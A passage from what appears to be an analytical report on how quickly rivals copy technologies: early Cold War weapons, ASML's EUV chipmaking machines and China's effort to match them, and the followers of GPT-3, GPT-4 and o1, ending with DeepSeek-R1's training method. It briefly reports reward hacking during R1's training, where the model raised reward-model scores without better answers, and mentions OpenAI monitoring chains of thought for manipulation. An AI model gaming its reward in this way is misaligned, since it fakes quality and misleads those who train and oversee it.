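| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
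| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Several of these gaps depend on what counts as a match. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb doesn't fit the Soviet date listed beside it. It runs to a 1955 test, which Ord describes as the first true Soviet fusion bomb, because the 1953 device got most of its power from fission. The gap would be roughly a year if the 1953 test counted. The one-month gap for human spaceflight ends with an American flight that didn't reach orbit, and the first American orbital flight came ten months after the Soviet one. The missile dates seem to refer to deployment. The Soviet Union was ahead in first flights, since the rocket that launched its satellite in 1957 was an intercontinental missile.

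The shortest gaps probably reflect work already under way rather than the time it took to copy. The Americans could launch a satellite in January, after the Soviet launch in October, only because they had been working on their own for years. The atomic bomb is a partial case of this, since Kurchatov's small project was nearly three years old when the Americans tested their bomb. An imitation lag of a few months may therefore mean that the follower copied very fast, or that it had almost finished before there was anything to copy.

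## Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a machine still hard to copy

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips, are good evidence that engineers don't copy everything faster now than they copied the atomic bomb. The Dutch company ASML shipped the first two in 2006, and the first phones with chips made on its later models went on sale in 2019. In late 2026 ASML was still the only company selling them, although China had spent years trying to build its own.

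### How the machine prints a chip

Lithography uses light to project a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, a bit like projecting a slide. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. When ASML started in 1984, chipmakers used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard EUV machines print features as small as 13 nanometres, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

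The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, focus the light further through a layer of very pure water. A chipmaker without EUV can get finer patterns by exposing the same chip layer several times on an immersion machine, but this costs more and ruins more chips.

Almost everything, even air, absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each one twice, and turning the tin into glowing plasma. The most advanced models weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. A machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

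ASML designs the whole machine but relies on other firms for many of the hardest parts. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that ASML published, names the main suppliers.

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Turns tin droplets into light | Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013 |
| Laser | Fires at the droplets | TRUMPF in Germany |
| Optics | Shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer | Zeiss in Germany |
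| Stages, sensors and mask handlers | Hold, move and align the wafer and mask | Partly the United States |

These are only the best-known suppliers. ASML has about 5,100 in total, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### Why ASML ended up alone

EUV lithography originated outside ASML. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita produced the first images in the mid-1980s and met scepticism when he presented them. American national laboratories took up the idea, funded by the government and later also by chipmakers such as Intel. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and joined the American effort two years later. Japan also had its own programmes.

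| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2001 | A small ASML team starts on a prototype |
| 2006 | Two demonstration machines go to research institutes in Belgium and New York State |
| 2008 | The New York institute prints the first full-size test chips |
| 2010 | A pre-production machine goes to Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships the first production model |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-made chips |

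Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, but ASML says its team started building it that year, so the 2006 date is safer for measuring a lag.

At the time of the Samsung delivery, the machine could print chips, but too slowly for anyone to make money with it. The 2006 model printed five wafers an hour, according to slides that Stoeldraijer (2009) presented for ASML, and the main obstacle to going faster was the brightness of the light. Hofman reports that 250 watts was enough for 125 wafers an hour, but ASML did not introduce a source that strong until 2018. Volume production began in 2019, nine years after the Samsung delivery. Jos Benschop, who ran the programme, had once predicted it by 2006.

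ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, which few companies would have done. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to help fund the work in return for stakes in the company. Nikon and Canon, which had long dominated lithography, never produced a commercial EUV machine. The South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho uses their failure as a warning to China in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). AI Futures Project thinks Nikon and Canon had trouble making wafers reliably and at scale. Their biggest likely customers' investment in ASML presumably also hurt them.

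### China's attempt

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and in 2022 it widened its own controls on chipmaking technology. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

China began an aggressive drive in 2019 to recruit chip experts working abroad. Reuters found signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Other former ASML engineers went to a secret project in Shenzhen. One received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues there also working under aliases.

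The Shenzhen team finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. The engineers failed to match the size of ASML's machine, so they built a much larger one to get more power. It uses parts from old ASML machines and the second-hand market, along with export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. When Reuters described it in December 2025, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

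Nobody had reported a working chip from the prototype by the autumn of 2026. In September, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) described its status just as Reuters had. The main public news came in October, when the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. The company claimed that 90% of the source's components were Chinese, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the source three to five years from mass production. If printing speed rises in proportion to the source's power, a machine otherwise as good as ASML's would print seven or eight wafers an hour at 15 watts, only slightly more than ASML's 2006 model. ASML's customers now have 500-watt sources, according to a paper abstract on SemiWiki.

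And a light source is only one part of the machine. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* criticizes press coverage on this point, because reporters had called another Chinese light source an EUV tool.

China has got further with immersion DUV. It began producing its own machines in July 2026 and planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML shipped its first immersion machine 22 years earlier, in 2004, but for most of that time Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines and had little reason to risk their output on a worse one. China's flagship DUV machine still uses German lenses, made by Zeiss, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Zeiss says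 it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

### When a copy might arrive

The Chinese targets of 2028 and 2030 are for working chips from a prototype EUV machine. Most outside forecasts put a Chinese EUV machine at least a decade away, but the forecasts are mostly about machines that chipmakers can use commercially. This difference explains much of the disagreement. ASML took 11 years to get from test chips to products. If China made its first chips in 2030 and then took just as long, it would have commercial production in 2041.

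AI Futures Project gets a similar answer in two ways:

- The industry took 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's use of it for a more advanced generation of chips in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015 or 2021, two possible starting dates for China's effort, gives 2038 or 2044.
- The Shenzhen prototype resembles the machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from that 2020 milestone. Counting from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

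Other estimates are close to these. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, roughly 15 years before mass production. *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (권, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss's chip division called 15 years a reasonable estimate but added that China's progress was hard to judge. Both estimates point to about 2041. However, ASML is the only company to have taken EUV lithography to mass production, and at least two of the three estimates rest on its timetable, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

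A follower could move faster than that timetable. ASML started with a small team and modest resources, and it tried xenon before settling on tin. Chinese engineers already know that tin works, and China's latest national chip fund aims to invest $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. However, ASML had Zeiss to make its optics, and a Chinese follower would not.

Many of the people giving estimates also have something to gain. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, in an interview covered by 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). He gave the same range in 2024, so either China has not narrowed the gap in two years or the figure is very rough. ASML wants to keep selling older machines to China, and those sales are easier to defend if China is far behind. Chinese firms and local governments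 have the opposite incentive. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that announcing breakthroughs helps them win recognition and money from Beijing.

### Why knowing how wasn't enough

China has used most of the ways companies normally learn from a rival. The published science is open to everyone. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* notes that one company has a monopoly on the tools even though the research community is global. A follower can learn from papers and patents which approach worked and avoid some dead ends, but it still needs a mirror accurate enough to use.

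Hiring former ASML engineers helped much more. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. But they brought mainly what ASML knew, and ASML's suppliers hold much of the tacit knowledge behind the machine. ASML also restricts EUV information to selected employees.

In the Shenzhen project, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. They can learn from this what a part looks like and how it fits, but much less about how to make it.

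The mirrors are probably the hardest part to copy. Each takes months to make, and Reuters' sources said the prototype lags mainly because the team has struggled to get optics like Zeiss's. A Chinese institute got EUV light working in the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. The team can't buy them from Zeiss, because the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. ASML's contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

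China has to copy much of the supplier network as well as the machine, and the suppliers have to improve together. For example, TRUMPF and ASML needed a new laser module to keep the light source stable at 250 watts. They took it from prototype to industrial part in nine months, according to TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*. A Chinese team with the same problem might first have to find a firm that could make such a laser. The electronics company Huawei now coordinates many of the Chinese firms involved, which should help.

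Even after a rival built a complete machine, getting it to work well in a factory would take years. Chipmakers have to adjust the masks, coatings and design software around it, and each change affects the others. They also need to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They can only find out what ruins chips by processing a lot of wafers, and when the yield is poor, they may struggle to tell whether the lithography machine or another step is at fault.

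This makes it hard for a new supplier to enter the market, because chipmakers don't want to use its machines until they are good, and the machines won't get good until chipmakers use them. The Chinese firm SMEE built a prototype of a fairly basic DUV machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine" in its factory. Export controls may be easing this problem, since Chinese chipmakers that can't buy ASML's best machines have more reason to try domestic ones.

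### The same decade as the AI cases

DeepSeek released R1 at about the time the Shenzhen team finished its prototype. R1 came 4.3 months after o1-preview, while the prototype came more than 18 years after ASML's first demonstration machines and still couldn't make a chip. Both were Chinese efforts to catch up with foreign technology under American export controls, though the controls restrict AI developers' access to chips, not to the models they want to match. A general speeding-up of technology can't explain why catching up took months in AI and is taking decades in lithography.

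The size of the difference is harder to measure. No rival has finished copying EUV, so the lag so far is only a minimum. Counting from 2006 also includes many years when China wasn't trying very hard. If its serious effort began with the 2019 recruitment drive, the prototype took about six years. ASML took five years from the start of work on its own prototype, or nine from the start of its programme. Six years is still slow for a copy, much as the Soviet bomb was.

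Some of the delay also comes from the embargo rather than the difficulty of copying the machine. Chinese AI developers can use many of their rivals' models over the internet, while Chinese engineers can't legally buy an EUV machine. If ASML could sell to China freely, a team there could study a complete working machine, although demand for a Chinese version would also be much weaker. Nikon's and Canon's failures suggest that building one would still be difficult. Both companies had decades of experience in lithography and faced no embargo, but neither brought an EUV machine to market.

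An EUV machine is also only one control, and one of the most complicated machines ever built, so it can't show that physical products in general are slow to copy. Other chipmaking equipment has been easier to replace. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022. By September 2026 it was moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. Those tools are also physical products, from the same country and decade, so the long EUV lag is probably due more to the mirrors, the supplier network and the years of factory learning than to EUV being a physical technology.

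## GPT-3 and GPT-4, when catching up took one to two years

Rivals have sometimes taken one to two years to match a new AI model. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Both are language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Each time, a rival announced a comparable closed model about a year later, and developers who shared their models' weights took between 16 months and about two years. In the 1980s, most American research managers gave a similar range, one to three years, for copying a major new product.

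### When rivals matched each model

Times in the table start from the date OpenAI made each model public. The GPT-3 rows come from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). The GPT-4 rows come from Epoch AI and from a TIME article about an earlier Epoch study.

| OpenAI's model | First match | Access | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | Kept private for a year | 7 |
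| GPT-3 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs), August 2021 | Closed | About 14 |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | Weights for approved researchers | 23 |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM (BigScience), July 2022 | Weights for anyone | About 25 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), early 2024 | Closed | About 12 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | Weights for anyone | 16 |

The seven-month lag for Gopher is measured from when OpenAI published GPT-3 to when DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training its model. Cottier roughly guesses that OpenAI had finished GPT-3 about seven months before publishing it, which would make the working-copy lag about 14 months. DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that the laboratory had begun building larger language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though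 GPT-3 spurred the work.

Meta built OPT-175B as a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) called the two models comparable. Cottier counted a copy as successful if its scores were within 2% of the original's. OPT-175B was about 2% worse on average across 14 tests, so it only just passed. Some users found it much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later said he would probably no longer count it as a success. BLOOM was roughly similar to GPT-3. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had released a model clearly better than GPT-3 for anyone to download.

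This report compares GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days.

The date when open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 is less certain. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML test. But OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores four points lower on Epoch's index than the original, and Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B had passed the update by April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4 first came out. Using different tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models didn't catch even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, until Llama 3.1 405B. The open-weight lag for GPT-4 was therefore 13 months, 16 months or longer, depending on the test and the version of GPT-4.

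### How the methods behind GPT-3 spread

Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3 itself, and consulted about 30 experts. Seven of the nine were what he called GPT-3-like, meaning roughly that they had a similar design and used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. He looked at four routes by which a developer could get such a model:

- downloading one that somebody else had published
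- replicating an existing model closely
- making a modest change to a known method, which he called incremental research
- finding the same idea independently.

Before OPT-175B, developers mostly arrived at GPT-3-like models through incremental research. Cottier found nine models made this way, none of whose developers had made the weights widely available. Exact copying was rare, probably because a bigger model or one in another language gets more attention than a duplicate. Only Meta and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, clearly set out to replicate GPT-3. The largest model EleutherAI produced in that effort was GPT-NeoX-20B, which was much smaller and weaker than GPT-3.

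Independent discovery seems to have mattered little. Without the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's earlier paper on how performance improves with scale, Cottier thinks it would have taken another six months for anyone else to develop a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the same scaling laws. His 90% range is one to 18 months.

The followers had a detailed public recipe. In every case Cottier studied, the developers published the model's architecture, training process and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. EleutherAI adopted many of OpenAI's hyperparameters, which he estimates saved it about a month. For a close copy of a GPT-3-like model, knowing all the hyperparameters would save about 8% of the total computing cost.

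OpenAI did not publish the software it used to train GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, since Meta had more engineers and money. The lack of public training data delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. The chipmaker NVIDIA filled much of the software gap in April 2021, with a paper and code for splitting the training of very large models across thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used NVIDIA's code.

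All these figures are rough, and many of Cottier's 90% ranges span a factor of ten. His central estimates for EleutherAI add up to about four months, and a richer follower would have lost less time. If these estimates are roughly right, published details explain only a few months of the lag.

### Money, skill and seeing the point

The biggest obstacle for most followers was compute, the processing power needed for training. The next biggest was finding engineers who could keep such a large training run going. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final GPT-3 run and $49 million including trials and failures. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run for OPT-175B and about $6 million including trials and failures. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Zhang and colleagues still described models of this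 kind as hard to replicate without significant capital.

Salaries and data cost far less than compute. In the average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though that ratio doesn't account for how hard it is to hire the right people. Meta released a logbook of the infrastructure problems its team ran into, which made some of the team's tacit knowledge public.

A skilled team needs less money, and Cottier used a simple formula to show how much less:

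total compute cost = Q × p × K × D ÷ U

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the rental price per operation at the chips' top speed. K is the whole project's compute divided by the final run's, D is the fraction of the rental price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of top speed that its engineers achieve. For a model of GPT-3's size on chips rented in 2022, Q × p was about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory with its own chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and would spend about $1 million. A less experienced team renting its chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would spend about $8.6 million for the same result.

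In practice Cottier allowed somewhat more. He thought a team with $2 million would have needed the skill and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, while $10 million would have been enough for about four people with two years of experience between them. EleutherAI may have had the people, but it depended on donated computing time and could not get enough.

Google and DeepMind had the money, chips and engineers before GPT-3 came out. According to Cottier, they didn't appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. He estimates that Google finished a better model, PaLM, about 18 months after GPT-3 became public, and the delay probably had more to do with priorities than ability.

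GPT-3 fits the missing-piece story fairly closely. Laboratories that had nearly everything else lacked the idea that scale would pay off, and OpenAI gave it to them by publishing its result. As with the atomic bomb, just knowing that it worked was valuable. Publicity also mattered more than the paper. Searches for GPT-3 stayed very low for six weeks after publication, then rose sharply in July 2020, when early users began posting examples of what the model could do. Yet even the best-equipped followers took many months to act on the idea, and those without chips couldn't use it at all.

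### What OpenAI stopped publishing

Cottier was 70% confident in 2022 that the leading developers would publish less, and OpenAI did so within months. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict text, then adjusted it using human feedback. The report leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

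| Information | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General type of model | Published | Published |
| Size and detailed architecture | Published | Withheld |
| Hyperparameters and training process | Published | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

Outsiders had to guess GPT-4's size and how much text it was trained on. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so these figures imply almost 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI now estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵, less than a hundredth of that. A rival who believed the earlier figures might well have concluded that matching GPT-4 was hopeless.

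This secrecy had little visible effect on the lag, however. Counting from announcement to announcement, the first clear match took about 14 months for GPT-3 and 12 for GPT-4. The open-weight lag fell from about two years to 16 months, even though GPT-4 was much harder to match because it took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Comparing Gopher's seven months with the 12 months for Claude 3 Opus would suggest that secrecy slowed rivals down, but the Gopher figure only counts the time to a private model.

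Secrecy may still have slowed rivals, who might have caught up with GPT-4 even sooner if OpenAI had published its methods. Cottier thinks publication delays slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models. OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Withholding a method altogether should slow followers more than delaying its publication. But his estimates of how much published details helped suggest that withholding them would set a well-funded rival back by months, and OpenAI could hardly sell access to GPT-4 while hiding what the model could do.

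### Why later lags were shorter

The lags shrank quickly after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it on Epoch AI's index 38 days later. Fortune (2024) reported that by October, models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled it on some benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, roughly matched it on SemiAnalysis's tests in December, a lag of seven months. Epoch has since put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months.

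More money and chips must be part of the explanation. If a training run of GPT-3's size cost Meta $1.7 million, one of GPT-4's size would have cost around $100 million at the same prices. Few rivals were spending that much in early 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, used perhaps a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored six points lower on Epoch AI's index. By 2024 several rivals, including xAI and the French company Mistral, were training models with at least as much compute as GPT-4.

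Money can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points above GPT-4 with less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Better public training methods are one likely reason. For example, DeepMind researchers showed in March 2022 that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that correcting this alone cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by a factor of three.

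Another possible reason is that later followers had stronger models to learn from. None of the routes Cottier studied involved training on GPT-3's outputs, so the GPT-3 lags are a reasonable guide to how long copying took without distillation. By 2024 a developer could train on GPT-4's answers, either deliberately or because they had spread across the web. Public recipes also improved over the same period, so comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 can't separate the two effects. It can't isolate the effect of the supply of trained people either, because the investment that paid for more chips also paid for more engineers.

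The later steps were also smaller. GPT-4o scored less than two points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4 Turbo, so a rival that was only slightly behind could pass it with its next ordinary release. Leads on Epoch's index since GPT-4 have lasted a median of about seven weeks, but not all of them ended because a rival caught up. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1.

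## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

Rivals took about ten weeks to match some of the scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 130 days to match it more broadly. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November, then released R1, with downloadable weights and a detailed account of its training, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek was quick partly because it already had most of what it needed to build a reasoning model.

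### What o1-preview added

Researchers showed in 2022 that language models often do better on arithmetic and logic when asked to write out their reasoning step by step. OpenAI's advance was to train a model to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward based on the result, and adjusts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working.

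The largest gains were in maths. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o got 9.3% of the problems right with one attempt at each. o1-preview got 44.6%, and the full version of o1, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, got 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the three models scored 50.6%, 73.3% and 77.3%. Human evaluators preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

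OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME. One showed accuracy rising smoothly with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising smoothly with more time to think about each question. Both graphs used a logarithmic scale for computing power, so steady gains required repeatedly multiplying the compute. These graphs were probably the most useful part of the announcement for a rival deciding whether to invest in reasoning models.

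### What OpenAI kept back

The announcement left out the size of the model, the problems it was trained on, the exact algorithm and how OpenAI decided which answers to reward. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought (the steps the model writes before its answer) and instead showed users a summary written by a model.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's raw chains of thought from users. It wanted to be able to monitor them for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. This meant it couldn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Rivals could have used a large number of raw chains of thought for distillation, but OpenAI published only a few as examples.

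People guessed how o1 worked even though OpenAI hid its reasoning. On the day of the release, Wu (2024), in *OpenAI Releases o1-preview*, wrote that a language model had produced the chains of reasoning used for training, and that OpenAI had kept the ones that led to correct answers. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, but it was a sensible guess because researchers had published a method of that kind, STaR, in 2022.

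### From the first previews to R1

The table lists the main followers that had a percentage score on the 2024 AIME, with OpenAI's own models for comparison.

| Release date | Model | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 0 | 44.6% |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 69 | 52.5% |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 76 | 50.0% |
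| 5 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 84 | 74.4%, later 79.2% |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 130 | 77.5% |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 | 79.8% |

The Chinese start-up Moonshot launched a narrower model than DeepSeek's, k0-math, slightly earlier, on 16 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024). It beat o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on four fairly easy maths tests. On two harder tests, including the AIME, it reached only 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores, according to TMTPost's *Kimi Unveils New Math Reasoning Model, Rivals OpenAI's o1 Series* (2024). Google released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December.

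The November models were limited previews. DeepSeek (2024) advertised R1-Lite-Preview as matching o1-preview on two maths tests, and the newsletter *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry, Amazon and Anthropic Expand Partnership* reported that it beat o1-preview on three of six reasoning tests. But people could use it only on DeepSeek's website, for up to 50 messages a day, and Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024) noted that the company had not explained in detail how it trained the model. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read the model's full reasoning.

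Alibaba's open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview passed o1-preview on the AIME 76 days after o1-preview's release. It was much less reliable outside that test. The Decoder listed switching between languages, getting stuck in loops and poor common sense among its limitations. DeepSeek later measured it at 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, almost 19 points below o1-preview.

Small leads in these comparisons don't mean much. R1-Lite-Preview's advantage over o1-preview on the AIME is little more than one problem out of 15. DeepSeek also gave o1-preview's competitive programming rating as 1,428, while OpenAI gave it as 1,258. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* noticed a similar problem with MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek's comparison listed GPT-4o at 76.6%, which is 16.3 points higher than the 60.3% in OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek's preview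 beat o1-preview by only six points on the same test.

The January models came closer to fully matching o1. Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* called Moonshot's model the first from outside OpenAI to equal the full o1. R1 did about as well, and DeepSeek gave away its weights under a licence that also let people train new models on its outputs.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also found a 130-day lag for R1, using a general index of AI capability rather than a single test. The lag is much shorter when measured from the release of the full o1, which Brain Drip's *OpenAI o1* dates to 5 December 2024, 46 days before R1. But OpenAI had published the full o1's scores in September, and measured from then, the lag is still 130 days.

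The working-copy lag was probably longer. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions earlier rumours of a model codenamed Strawberry. If the method first worked in March 2024, for example, R1 would have been about ten months behind, minus the time DeepSeek kept its own model private. OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, in December, so DeepSeek had caught up with o1 but not with OpenAI's newest model.

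### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, to find out how far reinforcement learning could go without worked solutions to imitate.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reasoning problems all had answers that software could check: about 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. A correct maths answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model earned a separate reward for following the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

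For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method scored them against each other. If answer i gets reward rᵢ in a group of G answers, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If 12 of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would get only +0.6 and each wrong one −1.7. A rare success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than another success on an easy one.

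If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a later version of the method that drops such groups. The base model also has to be good, because if it never solves a problem, there is nothing for training to reinforce.

The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses two limits to keep training stable. One caps how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The method also saves computing power because it doesn't need a second model to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The older standard method does, and that second model is usually about as large as the first. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, the older method did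 nearly as well after careful tuning, so the newer one was probably convenient rather than essential for reasoning.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common because the model went back over its work more often, though nobody had shown it examples of this. Its scores and answer length both jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

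R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. To make these, it selected correct solutions by R1-Zero, and people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
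3. It had the resulting model answer many problems and kept the correct answers. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests, with other models scoring how helpful and harmless the answers were.

DeepSeek used the scores for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. With more steps using these scores, the model tended to learn to raise them without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. For the same reason, DeepSeek had not used scoring models to train R1-Zero's reasoning.

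### What R1 could do and what it cost

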